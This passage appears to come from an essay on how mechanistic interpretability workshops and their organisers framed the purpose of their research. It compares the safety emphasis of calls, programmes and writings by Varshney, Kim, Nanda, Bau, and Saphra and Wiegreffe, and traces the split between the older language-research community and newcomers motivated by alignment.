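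NEMI's organisers asked for abstracts of up to 500 words on "all aspects of interpretability" and gave no reason for the research in the call, so it is level 0, below the ICML call of the same year. But the NEMI programme has a morning panel on how mechanistic interpretability "can help keep AI safe and beneficial", and that title is level 2. Tegmark moderated the panel, and the panellists included David Krueger, who had co-organised the 2017 alignment workshop at NIPS.

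The programme fits the idea of a mixed community. The organisers invited everyone on neutral terms, then raised safety in a session for those who wanted it. Bau moderated a second panel in the afternoon, on the state of the field and its promising directions. The speakers included Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP. None of the 21 poster titles mentions safety, alignment or deception. The closest is about making language models less toxic.

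The call may also omit an argument for mechanistic interpretability because it is only a few sentences long, and because people who had already decided to attend a local workshop on the subject hardly needed one.

### What WHI's organisers wrote elsewhere

Perhaps organisers in every field are franker outside their calls. WHI's organisers are a useful test case because they wrote a good deal about interpretability and had no obvious ties to the alignment community.

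In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), published five months before the first WHI, Kush Varshney defined safety as reducing both the risk of harmful events and the uncertainty about them. Risk here means a danger whose probability is known, while uncertainty covers dangers whose probability is unknown, for instance because the training data don't resemble the cases the model is later used on.

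He then divided applications into those that need more than good average accuracy and those that don't. The first type includes medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where mistakes do serious harm and there are often too few cases to learn from. The second includes choosing the top news story on a web page, where mistakes hardly matter and there are billions of clicks to learn from.

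Varshney treated interpretability as a form of what engineers call inherently safe design, which means removing a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, leaving hydrogen out of an airship removes the hazard, while adding equipment to stop it igniting only controls it. A complex model may pick up quirks of its training data that make it accurate in tests but dangerous later, and a person who can read the model can find those quirks and remove them. Varshney accepted that this might make the model somewhat less accurate. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), which develops the same ideas, goes further and argues that explaining a black box afterwards doesn't make it inherently safe, because the explanation isn't the rule the model uses.

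All of this is level 1, like the 2017 WHI abstract, and the wording is similar. Varshney wrote about "consequential decisions that can have a profound effect on people's lives", and the WHI organisers wrote about doctors and judges whose decisions have profound consequences. When the organisers hoped that people could use predictions "safely", they probably meant roughly what Varshney did. He also mentioned the larger worry that machines would soon surpass human intelligence, but set it aside because he thought machine-learning systems might need safety engineering in any case.

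Been Kim's 2017 paper with Doshi-Velez discusses systems that optimise a stand-in for the real goal, which is close to what alignment researchers fear and goes beyond anything in the WHI abstract. But her later statements emphasise knowledge more than danger. According to an attendee's account of the 2025 actionable interpretability workshop, Kim said in the opening talk that interpretability brings what machines represent into human understanding. She called the opposite task, making machines' representations more like people's, "controllability", and the attendee puts the alignment problem under that heading.

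Her research matches the talk. She and Lisa Schut led a study that drew strategic concepts out of the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, including former world champions, using positions that AlphaZero could solve but the grandmasters couldn't. Nanda praised the study on 80,000 Hours. The idea is much like the hope in 2016 that people could learn about crime from a model that predicts it.

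| Who wrote it | Text | Main reason given | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision workshop organisers | Proposal, later on Manifund | Trustworthy models; visual science | 2 |
| Vision workshop organisers | Public call | None, but one topic mentions safer models | 1 |
| Vision workshop organisers | Front page | Visual science | 0 |
| ICML 2024 organisers | Call | Relying on models and correcting them | 1 |
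| Nanda | Alignment Forum announcement | Legitimacy and growth of the field | 0 |
| Nanda | 80,000 Hours interview | Testing and monitoring very capable systems | 3 |
| NEMI organisers | Call | None | 0 |
| NEMI organisers | Programme | Keeping AI safe (one panel) | 2 |
| Varshney | *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* | Removing hazards from consequential decisions | 1 |

### Two communities that share a word

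The idea that organisers were holding a mixed community together only works if the community really was mixed. Saphra and Wiegreffe make the best case that it was. They found that researchers use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

- research that finds the causal steps inside a network between its input and its output;
- any research that looks inside a network;
- any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community;
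- interpretability research in general.

The third meaning refers to people rather than methods, and Saphra and Wiegreffe explain it through the field's history. Language researchers had studied neural networks since about 2016. The people this meaning refers to were newcomers from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether. They had often joined because of arguments that language models pose an existential risk and that understanding the models could reduce it. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on forums such as LessWrong or at invitation-only workshops. Many language researchers didn't know the newcomers existed, and later complained that they were reinventing old methods.

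Saphra and Wiegreffe, who belong to the older community, sort papers by the lead authors' background, and count authors as mechanistic if they entered the field through the mechanistic or associated alignment community. This weakens their account, because it makes it partly true by definition that the mechanistic community cares about alignment. They do think the two groups share some motives, since both want to act responsibly, satisfy their curiosity and improve their tools. They think many of the newcomers also worry about catastrophe.

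A later survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), covers the same history and describes the two communities as "united by the same goal: AI safety". BlackboxNLP's calls don't support this, and a linguist who tests whether a network has learned subject-verb agreement isn't obviously working on safety.

The attendee at the 2025 workshop, who works on the readable additive models that Rich Caruana recommends for hospitals, also saw the division. They said that many newcomers came to interpretability through mechanistic work, which often starts from the alignment problem, while older work had aims such as spotting the asthma rule in medical data or helping surgeons during gallbladder operations, as Eric Wong described in the workshop's last invited talk. The attendee thought these older tasks depend heavily on experts such as doctors and astronomers, and that the discussions had neglected them.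 One person's impressions are weak evidence about the field, but they agree with Saphra and Wiegreffe's.

The ICML 2024 organisers said they aimed to bring separate groups together, and the workshop site lists Saphra as a panellist. Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), an e-mail inviting submissions, promised "an expansive view" of what furthers the field. A call that made existential risk the purpose of the research would have been poorly suited to welcoming linguists.

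The NeurIPS 2025 workshop is an exception. Its organisers were trying to attract at least as wide a crowd, but they added the word "deception" to the front page. They may have judged that by then the word no longer put anyone off.

### Did the organisers agree with each other?

By 2026, two of Nanda's fellow organisers from ICML 2024, Fazl Barez and Mor Geva, had publicly opposed making safety the only goal. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want interpretability to support decisions outside the field, and they count both safety and performance as legitimate aims. They name Nanda among those who treat safety as the only goal. Some people who hold that view regard better performance as a danger in itself, since insights that improve a model could also speed up risky AI.

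They do include alignment among the five areas where they think interpretability has a special advantage, and they argue that nobody can fully establish what a model is optimising for without looking inside it. The other four are failures that persist in larger models, precise repairs, better designs, and explanations that someone such as a radiologist can use. They also point out a difficulty for the safety motive, which is that most interpretability methods need access to a model's weights, but the owners of the powerful models that people worry about often keep the weights private.

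Bau disagrees from the opposite position. Orgad and colleagues report that in December 2025 he defended curiosity-driven research because nobody can predict which techniques will prove useful. Tegmark, his co-organiser at NEMI, had moderated the panel on safety. That doesn't mean Tegmark endorsed the panel's premise, but the two men plainly put different questions on the programme.

These differences are real, and they would leave a joint call with only the reasons everyone accepts. But except for Nanda's, the clearest statements date from late 2025 and 2026, after the mild calls of 2024, and the organisers may have agreed more when they wrote those calls. Disagreement on a committee is also hard to distinguish from tact toward a divided community, since both lead to the same cautious wording. Of the four explanations, the mixed community fits the most texts because it covers NEMI, and it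 is the only one that organisers came close to stating. The audience explanation works better for the NeurIPS 2022 safety workshop, whose organisers named existential risk on LessWrong but not in the conference abstract.

Organisers' funding is weak evidence of why they thought interpretability mattered. Open Philanthropy recommended $70,000 for Nanda's independent research and filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". That category shows what the funder hoped for, but the grant wasn't for a workshop, and it isn't needed to explain Nanda's interest in safety. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues that safety shouldn't be the only goal, even though Saphra and a co-author had a technical AI safety grant from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called.
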